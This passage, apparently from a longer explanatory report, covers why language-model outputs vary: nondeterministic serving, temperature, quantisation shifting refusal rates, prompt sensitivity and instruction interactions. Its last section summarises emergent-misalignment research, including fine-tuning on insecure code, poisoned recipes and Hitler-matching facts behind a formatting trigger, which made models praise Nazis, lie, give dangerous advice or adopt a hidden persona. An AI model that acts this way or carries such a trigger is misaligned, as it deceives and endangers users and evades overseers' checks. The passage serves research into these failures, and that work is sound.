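If chance affects each problem equally, the expected spread in scores is about four times as large for 30 problems as for 500. AIME'24 is also harder, so the model is probably unsure of more of its answers. Even so, 9.15 is suspiciously high, because the formula would give 9.13 if the model had tossed a coin on all 30 problems. Either the 12 set-ups produced an unusually wide spread by chance, or some of them made the model worse.

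Another of the paper's experiments suggests that chance explains the differences between set-ups. The researchers raised the temperature to 0.7 and compared six set-ups, averaging the results of many answers to each problem. For the same model in BF16, the standard deviation across the set-ups on AIME'24 fell to 1.72 points with 16 answers per problem and to 0.37 with 64. Averaging would not have removed the difference if one set-up had made the model worse at mathematics.

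On MATH500, the model's wording differed between set-ups for 99.6% of the problems, but its accuracy varied by only about a point, so most wording changes did not affect the score. The models tested were small, with seven or eight billion weights, and date from 2024 and 2025. The Feynman test shows that the wording of much larger models changes too, but it did not measure whether their scores change.

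### Making a server repeat itself

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the new routines were slower. A job on a smaller model that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. This version still slowed the work by 34% on average, and its developers recommend it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

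Computing in FP32 also helps, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles both memory use and running time. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation, which needs 34% less memory than using FP32 throughout. FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller but does not fix the order of addition, so a few answers still differ. Even with a fixed order, a different type of GPU or a new software version may give slightly different numbers.

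Exact repetition can matter in training as well. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the model's answers while another updates the weights. If the two round differently, the updates rely on slightly wrong probabilities for the answers. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, this mismatch caused the model's reward to collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the lab either corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs' arithmetic identical.

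Batch size can change whether a model refuses a harmful request or complies, though this is rare. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three small models at temperature 0 and reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand. Only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. A wider, automatically scored comparison of 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%. Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had changed before. Under ordinary serving, 22 changed again, but none did when the order of addition was fixed.

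### Temperature

Raising the temperature adds much more variation than rounding does. If one token is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 81 times as likely at 0.5 and only three times as likely at 2. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested refusals on 876 prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which answers flipped between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Across the four models in the study, however, compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to help anyone.

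Developers can also make random draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting number the software uses to generate them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed does not make rounding repeatable. For that, the server also needs to add numbers in a fixed order. SGLang's deterministic mode offers both a fixed seed and a fixed order of addition.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that deterministic runs are misleading because they hide rare failures. For example, if a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time, a single run at temperature 0 will probably miss it, whereas 300 random draws have a 95% chance of including it. This is a good argument against testing only at temperature 0, but a weaker one against deterministic servers, because a tester can use 300 seeds to draw 300 answers from such a server and then reproduce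 the dangerous answer exactly.

### Quantisation and refusals

Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model fits in less memory. A 4-bit weight, for instance, can take only 16 values. Because this alters the weights themselves, it can cause a systematic shift in behaviour as well as random changes to individual answers. Suppose that a developer gives n harmful prompts to the original model and to a quantised copy. The copy complies with a of the prompts that the original refused, and refuses b of those that the original answered. Then

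share of prompts that changed = (a + b) / n

net shift = (a − b) / n

Random variation changes answers in both directions, so a large share of answers can change while the net shift stays near zero. A systematic shift moves more answers one way than the other.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used this method on three small models. Rerunning the original models gave identical text every time, so the server added no variation. The 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, with no significant net shift, but the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B did shift toward refusal. On 400 prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving, it refused 54 that the original had answered and answered 13 that the original had refused. About 17% of the verdicts changed, and compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%.

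The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it was no better at recognising harm. In a different test, however, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original (24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0%).

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Quantisation changes each weight by a small rounding error. Kaya built versions of Llama in which these errors were half as large, twice as large, reversed in sign, or replaced by shuffled or random errors of the same overall size.

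| Change to Llama's weights | Change in compliance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Half the rounding error | −5.8 |
| The real 4-bit copy | −10.3 |
| Twice the rounding error | −17.8 |
| Rounding error with its sign reversed | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six versions | −1.1 |

The +3.7 could be chance by itself, but across all the versions, refusals clearly depended on the exact pattern of rounding errors. The six shuffled or random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a developer who knew only the size of the errors could not have predicted which way the model would shift. With the errors halved, a standard measure of the model's ability to predict text barely changed, but compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

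Checking the quality of a model's ordinary answers can miss much larger changes in how often it refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 11 copies of small models made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Seven of them kept the quality of their ordinary answers but refused harmful requests less often, by 12 to 68 points. The 8-bit copies changed by less than 3 points, but so did copies made with another popular method that uses about 4 to 5 bits per weight, which makes the number of bits a poor guide to the risk.

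The results also depend on the test and the particular copy. In Kadadekar's study, the AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often than the original. In Kaya's study, which used different prompts, an AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change. Neither study included a model with more than about seven billion weights, so the figures may not apply to the largest models. For small models, they are a good reason to test each quantised copy against its original.

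Deterministic serving removes the differences between repeated runs of the same copy of a model, but it does not correct a systematic shift between the original and the copy. A copy that wrongly answers a harmful request will then do so every time. Deterministic serving can make the shift easier to measure, because any remaining difference between the original and the copy must come from the weights.

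### Three faults at Anthropic

Ordinary faults in serving software can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to handle texts of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed work made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had far more, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the earlier ones.

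On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault came from an earlier rounding problem. To avoid nonsense, Claude's software considers only the more probable tokens. It calculated their probabilities in 16 bits, but the program that prepares code for TPUs converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

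In late August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The results also depended on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic undid the change and later switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

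As with the Claude Code changes in 2026, users' reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve the public.

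Deterministic serving might have shortened the search for the token-selection bug. Engineers found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. On a deterministic server, they could have replayed a bad answer until they found the step that produced it. Deterministic serving would not have prevented the routing fault, because requests sent to the wrong servers would have received the same poor answers every time.

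## Why can rewording a prompt change what a model does?

Rewording a prompt changes the tokens a model receives, and so the activations it computes from them, even though the model's weights stay the same. As a result, two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can lead to different answers. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. They disagree about how much of it remains in current models, partly because some measure average scores and others look at individual answers.

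### Early measurements

In 2024 Melanie Sclar and colleagues presented FormatSpread, a method that keeps the words of a prompt and changes only details such as capital letters, spacing, and the character between a label and its text. These changes shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, by up to 76 percentage points on the same task. This was the largest gap, so it doesn't show how much formatting matters on a typical task.

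*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a thesis that reviews this research, cites the figure and several similar ones. One comes from Cao and colleagues, who found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for a chat model with 70 billion weights. Its scores varied slightly more from prompt to prompt than those of a model a tenth its size, so making models bigger did not solve the problem.

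### How sensitive current models are

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the questions in six multiple-choice tests. Changes to words included typos, split words and extra spaces. Padding put characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Added context included personas and emotional phrases. Paraphrases reworded the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the most harmful version of each type of change, averaged over the six tests.

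| Model | Words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrases lowered most of these models' scores much less than typos did. GPT-5 is the exception, but it ran with its reasoning set to the minimum and might do better in normal use. All the figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the researchers ran each version once and picked the lowest score of its type, and some scores will be low by chance. When Claude Opus 4.5 was allowed to reason before answering, its average loss from three kinds of change to words fell only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

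An accuracy score does not distinguish a model that always fails the same questions from one that fails different questions under different wordings. To separate them, let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that a model answers correctly. Its instability is then

V(prompt) = average over questions of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose two models both score 80%. One gets the same 80% of questions right in every version, so every pᵢ is 0 or 1 and V(prompt) is 0. The other gets each question right in 80% of its versions, so V(prompt) is 0.16, which is all the variance in its results. Romanou and colleagues found that instability made up more than a quarter of the variance for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and about half for most of the other models. These shares include typos and any random variation between runs, so the share due to rewording alone must be smaller.

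Some studies of strong models find no average effect from changing the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three ways of prompting eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and found no significant difference for any model. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, although a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), four models had to choose whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object. Their preferences did not shift reliably across 262 paraphrased dilemmas.

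Rewording a prompt can have a larger effect when the task is open-ended. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature, using six wordings of the request, and scored the novelty of ten responses to each. Depending on the wording, the average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. Ten responses per wording is a small sample, and Opus's highest average came from one unusual wording, while its other five lay between 3.80 and 4.50. Still, these models are among the newest, and a developer who tried only one wording could have badly misjudged how inventive they are.

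### Sensitivity or bad scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the answers. One common method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as the model's choice, ignoring what the model writes. If a prompt leads the model to start with "The answer is", all four letters may be very unlikely at that point, and their ranking may mean little. Other methods look for an exact match, so they can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly.

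The researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each set. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read each response and compared it with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open-source models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between them rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, where the conventional scorer could already recognise equivalent expressions, results varied little between templates under either method.

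This is good evidence that crude scoring can produce large gaps even when the model's answers barely differ. LLaMA-2-13B was not among the seven models, so it is unclear how much of FormatSpread's 76-point gap comes from scoring.

But individual answers can change a lot even when the average stays steady, as they did in Hua and colleagues' own data. They had people check a sample of answers, and for only 73% of questions was the verdict the same under all 12 templates. For a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%.

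*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found much the same with an original question and five paraphrases. On average, models chose the same answer for all six wordings on 70% to 85% of questions. Sadrieh's experiments on four models help explain why the averages move so little. A wording that hurt on one example often helped on another, and few wordings were best or worst for every example. This interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples.

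Using a model as the judge also introduces another prompt, which has a wording of its own. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judge models several versions of the same instructions. One version asked whether a response was understandable, and another whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. The researchers measured agreement between the verdicts with a statistic called kappa:

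κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same, but averaged 0.40 across models and tasks when they varied. The researchers' headline figure is lower, at 0.24. Human annotators given the same variants reached 0.80.

This weakens Hua and colleagues' remedy less than it may seem. Their judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it, and two judge models gave almost identical results. Subasic and colleagues' judges mostly rated vaguer qualities, such as whether a conversation was interesting, and agreed more when they rated factual matters. Averaging repeated scores also helps. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two judge models scored each solution to a mathematics problem 64 times, and the rankings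 based on their average scores were nearly the same under different judging instructions, with correlations of about 0.95.

### Stable across runs, different across wordings

A developer may run a prompt ten times, get the same answer each time, and conclude that the model's answer is reliable. In fact the repetition shows only that the answer is stable for that exact prompt. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on genes and asked for the 20 most important. Over ten runs of each prompt, each model's list hardly changed. Riasat then compared the lists from two wordings using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. If k genes are on both lists of 20,

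J = k / (40 − k)

| Model | Jaccard index between the two wordings | Genes in common, if both lists had 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

Riasat acknowledges that the two prompts did not mean quite the same thing. One stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the effect, so a careful human analyst might also have produced two different lists. A perfect score for consistency also does not show that an answer is right. In a related task, Claude gave the same list every time, but none of the genes on it matched the reference analysis.

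The judges in Subasic and colleagues' study showed the same pattern at a temperature close to zero. Raising the temperature to 0.7 reduced agreement between runs of an unchanged prompt to 0.39, so rewording the instructions disrupted these judges' results about as much as deliberately adding a lot of randomness.

Rewording a prompt may add little variation when randomness is already high. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected responses from 42 models to 30 open-ended requests at a temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to different paraphrases. The effect of rewording is hard to judge without measuring how much responses to the same prompt vary. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), for instance, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 1,000 work tasks by whether AI could affect them.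 After the researchers reworded the system prompt, between 84.3% and 88.7% of the labels stayed the same. Some of the other labels might also have changed if the researchers had rerun the original prompt.

### From a different wording to a different answer

Like a rounding error, a new wording can change an answer through a modest shift if the model is nearly undecided. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%. The log-odds of "yes" are

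ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

If a new wording lowers the log-odds by 0.4, they become −0.2, and the probability of "yes" is

1 / (1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.45

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer from "yes" to "no" at temperature 0. It can also cause much larger shifts than rounding does, because it changes the input to every layer, starting with the first.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of how large the shift can be. At any layer, the model represents a prompt as a hidden state, a long row of activations. Call the hidden state h₀ for the original prompt and h₁ for the reworded one. Then, approximately,

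|Δ log π(y)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖

Here y is a possible next token, usually the letter of the correct answer, and π(y) is its probability. The left side is the change in the logarithm of that probability when the wording changes. On the right, Δh = h₁ − h₀ is the difference between the hidden states, and the double bars around it denote its length. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | h₀), is how steeply the log probability changes with the numbers in the hidden state. Similarly, on a hill of constant steepness, a walker's height cannot change by more than the steepness times the distance walked.

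Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with up to four billion weights, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same class generally moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to rewording because they push equivalent prompts apart.

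The argument has several gaps. A high upper limit allows a large change in the answer without showing that one happens. The actual first-order change is

Δ log π(y) ≈ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the difference. A walker who goes sideways along a hill can cover a long distance at the same height, and in the same way two hidden states can be far apart and give the same answer. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically only about 0.02. Moreover, the change in the final probability is one fixed number, whichever layer the calculation starts from. If the bound rises from layer to layer, it becomes a looser limit on that number, while the model's sensitivity stays the same.

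The distance may also grow partly because the rows get longer. Each layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state, which often increases its length, and two long rows can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first rescaled every row to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is only possible without that rescaling, so the contrast with the classifier is unreliable.

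The approximation is doubtful over such distances because it assumes that the gradient stays about the same from h₀ to h₁. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors. They did find that, within a family, models with a higher average bound tended to be more sensitive by an existing measure, but each family had only two or three models.

Their steering experiment is more direct. They ran one version of a prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from another version, and let the model finish the calculation. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, the average difference in log probability between versions was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, replacing it halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and replacing it three-quarters of the way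 through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about two. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models.

So the difference between the hidden states helps cause the difference in the answers. This is almost certain, since the later layers use only the earlier layers' results. If the replacement had covered every position in the text, the rest of the calculation would have been identical, and the answers would not have differed at all. The experiment also sets the distance between the hidden states to zero, so it doesn't test whether the size of the difference matters more than its direction. Moving the hidden state by the same distance in random directions would test that, much as Kaya did with random rounding errors in a model's weights.

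*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that starting a response with "Okay" moved a model's hidden states closer to those for training documents that contained long reasoning, while starting with "Answer" moved them towards those for short questions and answers. Words that seem interchangeable to a person may therefore be associated in the model with different kinds of text. The resemblance could be superficial, though. In one example, the model's hidden states were similar to those for reasoning, but it never worked out the answer.

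If so, a more specific prompt should leave less to such associations. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less between versions. Technical terms and explicit directions were common in the prompts that scored highest and varied least. Rewriting prompts to include them cut the variation by 40.7% on coding tasks. However, scores were capped at 100, so prompts that averaged close to 100 had little room to vary. Some versions also added irrelevant background or made the request vaguer, which goes beyond rewording.

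Developers can also train a model on many wordings of the same task, but different wordings can require opposite changes to the same weight. Sadrieh found such conflicts in 57% of the weights. A method that resolved them nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

### When instructions interact

A developer who adds a line to a system prompt usually adds it to many others. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines an interaction as the difference between the actual result and the result that the separate effects predict. For two instructions a and b,

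I = Y(both) − [Y(neither) + Δa + Δb]

where Y is the measured outcome and Δ is the effect of adding one instruction alone.

Two instructions can interact even when they push the model in the same direction and neither affects how the other works. For example, if the log-odds of some bad behaviour are −6 and each instruction raises them by 3, the probability of the behaviour is about 0.25% with neither instruction, 5% with one and 50% with both.

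| Instructions in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | 0.2% |
| Either one alone | −3 | 4.7% |
| Both | 0 | 50% |

If the two lines' separate effects on the probability simply added up, the behaviour would appear in about 9% of answers with both lines present. A developer who tested each line alone would see it in about one answer in 20, and might miss it in a short test.

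Two instructions for the same answer can also conflict. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models between one and 20 simple instructions at a time and checked automatically how many they followed. In one case, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to answer in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data between programs. This broke four of the other seven instructions, including requests for a heading and a summary line that the format had no place for, and the model gave no warning.

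| Share of instructions followed | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

Some of this decline comes from contradictory instructions. Anand and Chattaraj chose the instructions at random, and a set of 20 almost certainly included some that conflicted, such as limits of at most 50 and at least 150 words. To allow for this, they also tested every pair separately. Of the 231 pairs, 15 were logically impossible. About 12% of the other 216 failed significantly more often than the separate success rates predicted, although the published range of uncertainty, from 4.6% to 11.6%, stops just short of that figure. When asked for exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, for example, Sonnet never produced both, although the two instructions are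 compatible. Other combinations helped. For instance, requests for named sources tended to go better when another instruction created a section for them.

The strength of such effects depends on the instructions. *PRISM* (2026) asked judge models to give more or less weight to two qualities at once, and found that interactions were typically about a third as large as the separate effects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied hints about who the user was, and found that two hints together changed the response by only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate effects. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to questions for Qwen3 8B. Accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than under any single change, and the result depended on which change they made first.

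An instruction that is harmless on one task can also cause failures on another. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested seven models on programming tasks. Telling an agent to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop did no measurable harm when the task was clear. On a task with an ambiguous description, agents given this instruction failed three out of five runs because they did not open the file that listed the requirements, while agents without the instruction failed none. Stopping early is efficient only if the agent already has the information it needs, though five runs are too few to establish how often the instruction causes failures.

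Other instructions changed how much work the agents did. Asking for several approaches and a comparison multiplied reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 in six of the models, without improving their success rate. Repeating the task word for word had almost no effect on cost, so the extra work came from what the instruction asked for, not the prompt's length. The harness also mattered, as the same method of adjusting reasoning effort cut costs by about 19% in Claude Code and by about 75% in another harness, which used a lot of reasoning by default.

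Interactions between lines make it harder to find the cause of a problem. Anthropic blamed Claude Code's length limit only in combination with other prompt changes, and xAI blamed three lines of Grok's prompt together. A system prompt of 20 lines contains 190 pairs of lines and more than a million subsets, so developers cannot test every subset. Removing one line at a time is practical, but it can miss the cause. If either of two lines is enough to produce a behaviour, removing only one won't stop it, so both will look harmless.

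## How can narrow training change unrelated behaviour?

Fine-tuning can affect every conversation, including answers to questions quite unlike the training examples, whereas a prompt affects only the conversations that contain it. OpenAI found the goblins by accident, as Anthropic did Opus 4.7's dishonesty, and both companies published few controls. Other researchers have produced similar effects on purpose, which lets them compare a model trained on suspect examples with one trained on harmless versions of the same examples.

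### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. As expected, the model wrote insecure code. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

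*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses the experiment's two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The teaching control is more informative because the model learned to write the same flawed code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the user's purpose gave the flaws an innocent explanation, so the examples no longer implied a malicious assistant.

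Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching control could also produce misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it seven times and asked each copy the eight open-ended questions standard in this research, such as how to make a quick buck. Almost none of the answers were misaligned, but 7.1% were when the researchers added that the answer was for class materials, in wording that resembled the training data. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without that addition, and GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the innocent explanation had mostly confined the misalignment to prompts that looked like the training examples.

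Diluting bad examples with good ones can have a similar result. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

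Some side effects of fine-tuning on code occur whether or not the code is secure. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) rated the coherence of open-ended answers from 0 to 100. Qwen3's score fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after training on insecure code, and to 45.6 after training on secure code. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.5 to 95.8 with insecure code and to 98.4 with secure code. Without the secure-code comparison, a researcher might have blamed Qwen3's incoherence on the security flaws.

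### How a narrow lesson spreads

Tasks share weights, so a training step for one can change behaviour on another. Let B measure a behaviour outside the training data, such as the log-odds that the model gives harmful advice about money. For a small step with learning rate η, B changes by about

ΔB ≈ −η ∇L · ∇B

where ∇L and ∇B list how steeply the training loss L and the behaviour B change with each weight. To compute the dot product, multiply the two entries for each weight and add up the results. The products may largely cancel, and then B hardly moves, but nothing in the training loss makes them cancel.

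A model with two weights shows why the training loss can be the same whether a model learns to write bad code or to behave badly in general. Suppose the log-odds of writing bad code are −6 + a + c, and the log-odds of giving bad answers elsewhere are −6 + a. The weight a affects behaviour in general, while c affects only code. Both weights start at zero. Training on examples of bad code then raises the log-odds of bad code to 2.

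| What the model learns | a | c | Bad code | Bad answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| A narrow lesson | 0 | 8 | 88% | 0.2% |
| A mixture | 4 | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| A broad lesson | 8 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

The last three rows have the same loss because they fit the training examples equally well. Which one the model learns depends on the training algorithm. Here the loss depends only on the sum of a and c, so each step changes both by the same amount, and training arrives at the mixture. The mixture is also the smallest change to the weights, with a sum of squares of 4² + 4² = 32, compared with 8² = 64 for each of the other two. If a had twice as strong an effect on behaviour as c, 80% of the change in the log-odds would come from a, and bad answers elsewhere would reach 60%.

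Developers can make the loss favour the narrow lesson by adding a term to it. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes fine-tuning on bad medical advice with a penalty for changes in other domains, which amounts to

L = L(medical) + β · D(elsewhere)

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. In the two-weight model, the penalty would keep a near zero, so the trained behaviour would come from c.

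Real models can therefore learn the narrow lesson, although ordinary fine-tuning tends not to teach it. In a later paper on the same work, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the researchers measured the narrow and general solutions and found the general one more stable and more efficient. They also note that experts surveyed in advance did not predict emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that broad misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training examples fell. The researchers then tried 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time, on one model and dataset. None combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour elsewhere.

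The narrow lesson may also fit the examples slightly worse in practice. A comment under the post on narrow misalignment points out that a model which misbehaves only on medical questions has to recognise them, and pays a heavy penalty whenever it fails to. Suppose that such a model gives the bad training answer a probability of 0.9 on 99% of medical questions, but only 0.001 on the 1% that it does not recognise. Its average loss is

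0.99 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 6.908 ≈ 0.173

A model that gives bad answers everywhere has a loss of 0.105, so training would favour it.

Owain Evans, who led much of this research, offers another reason in an interview by Qureshi (2026). A chatbot's model plays a character, the helpful assistant, and fine-tuning can change that character. Someone who is malicious when writing Python but kind in everything else would be very odd, and such characters rarely appear in pretraining text, whereas generally bad characters are common. In the two-weight model, this would mean that pretraining has already given weight *a* a strong effect. Evans acknowledges that this is not a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

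Limited evidence suggests that pretraining affects how far misalignment spreads after narrow training. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers pretrained models on artificial tasks and varied the share of examples that showed the misaligned version. For an easy task, the share made little difference to how far later misalignment spread. For a hard one, the ratio of the spread to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased. The spread can also depend on which layers are fine-tuned. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that, in three models, fine-tuning only some of the early layers could spread unsafe traits to other subjects more than fine-tuning the whole network.

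### Harmless facts and historical characters

If fine-tuning changes the assistant's character, a model might take on a harmful character even from harmless examples. Betley and colleagues tested this in a December 2025 paper on what they call weird generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all included the same unusual formatting instruction.

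When Dubiński and colleagues used that format to ask such models their name, 31% of the replies included "Hitler". With the format, 11% of answers to the standard eight questions were also misaligned. Without it, the model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. The training data contained no political views, but Evans told Qureshi that the model expressed Hitler's, including plans to expand Germany. A filter checking each example separately would have found nothing wrong, because a detail such as liking Wagner fits many people. The model could combine the clues with what it had learned about Hitler in pretraining.

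Evans's team got a similar effect with characters who weren't villains, such as American presidents, including some of the earliest. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The examples fit a nineteenth-century character because the people who used those names mostly wrote long ago. They would fit a modern assistant who uses old names only for birds just as well.

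### Chunks of post-training data

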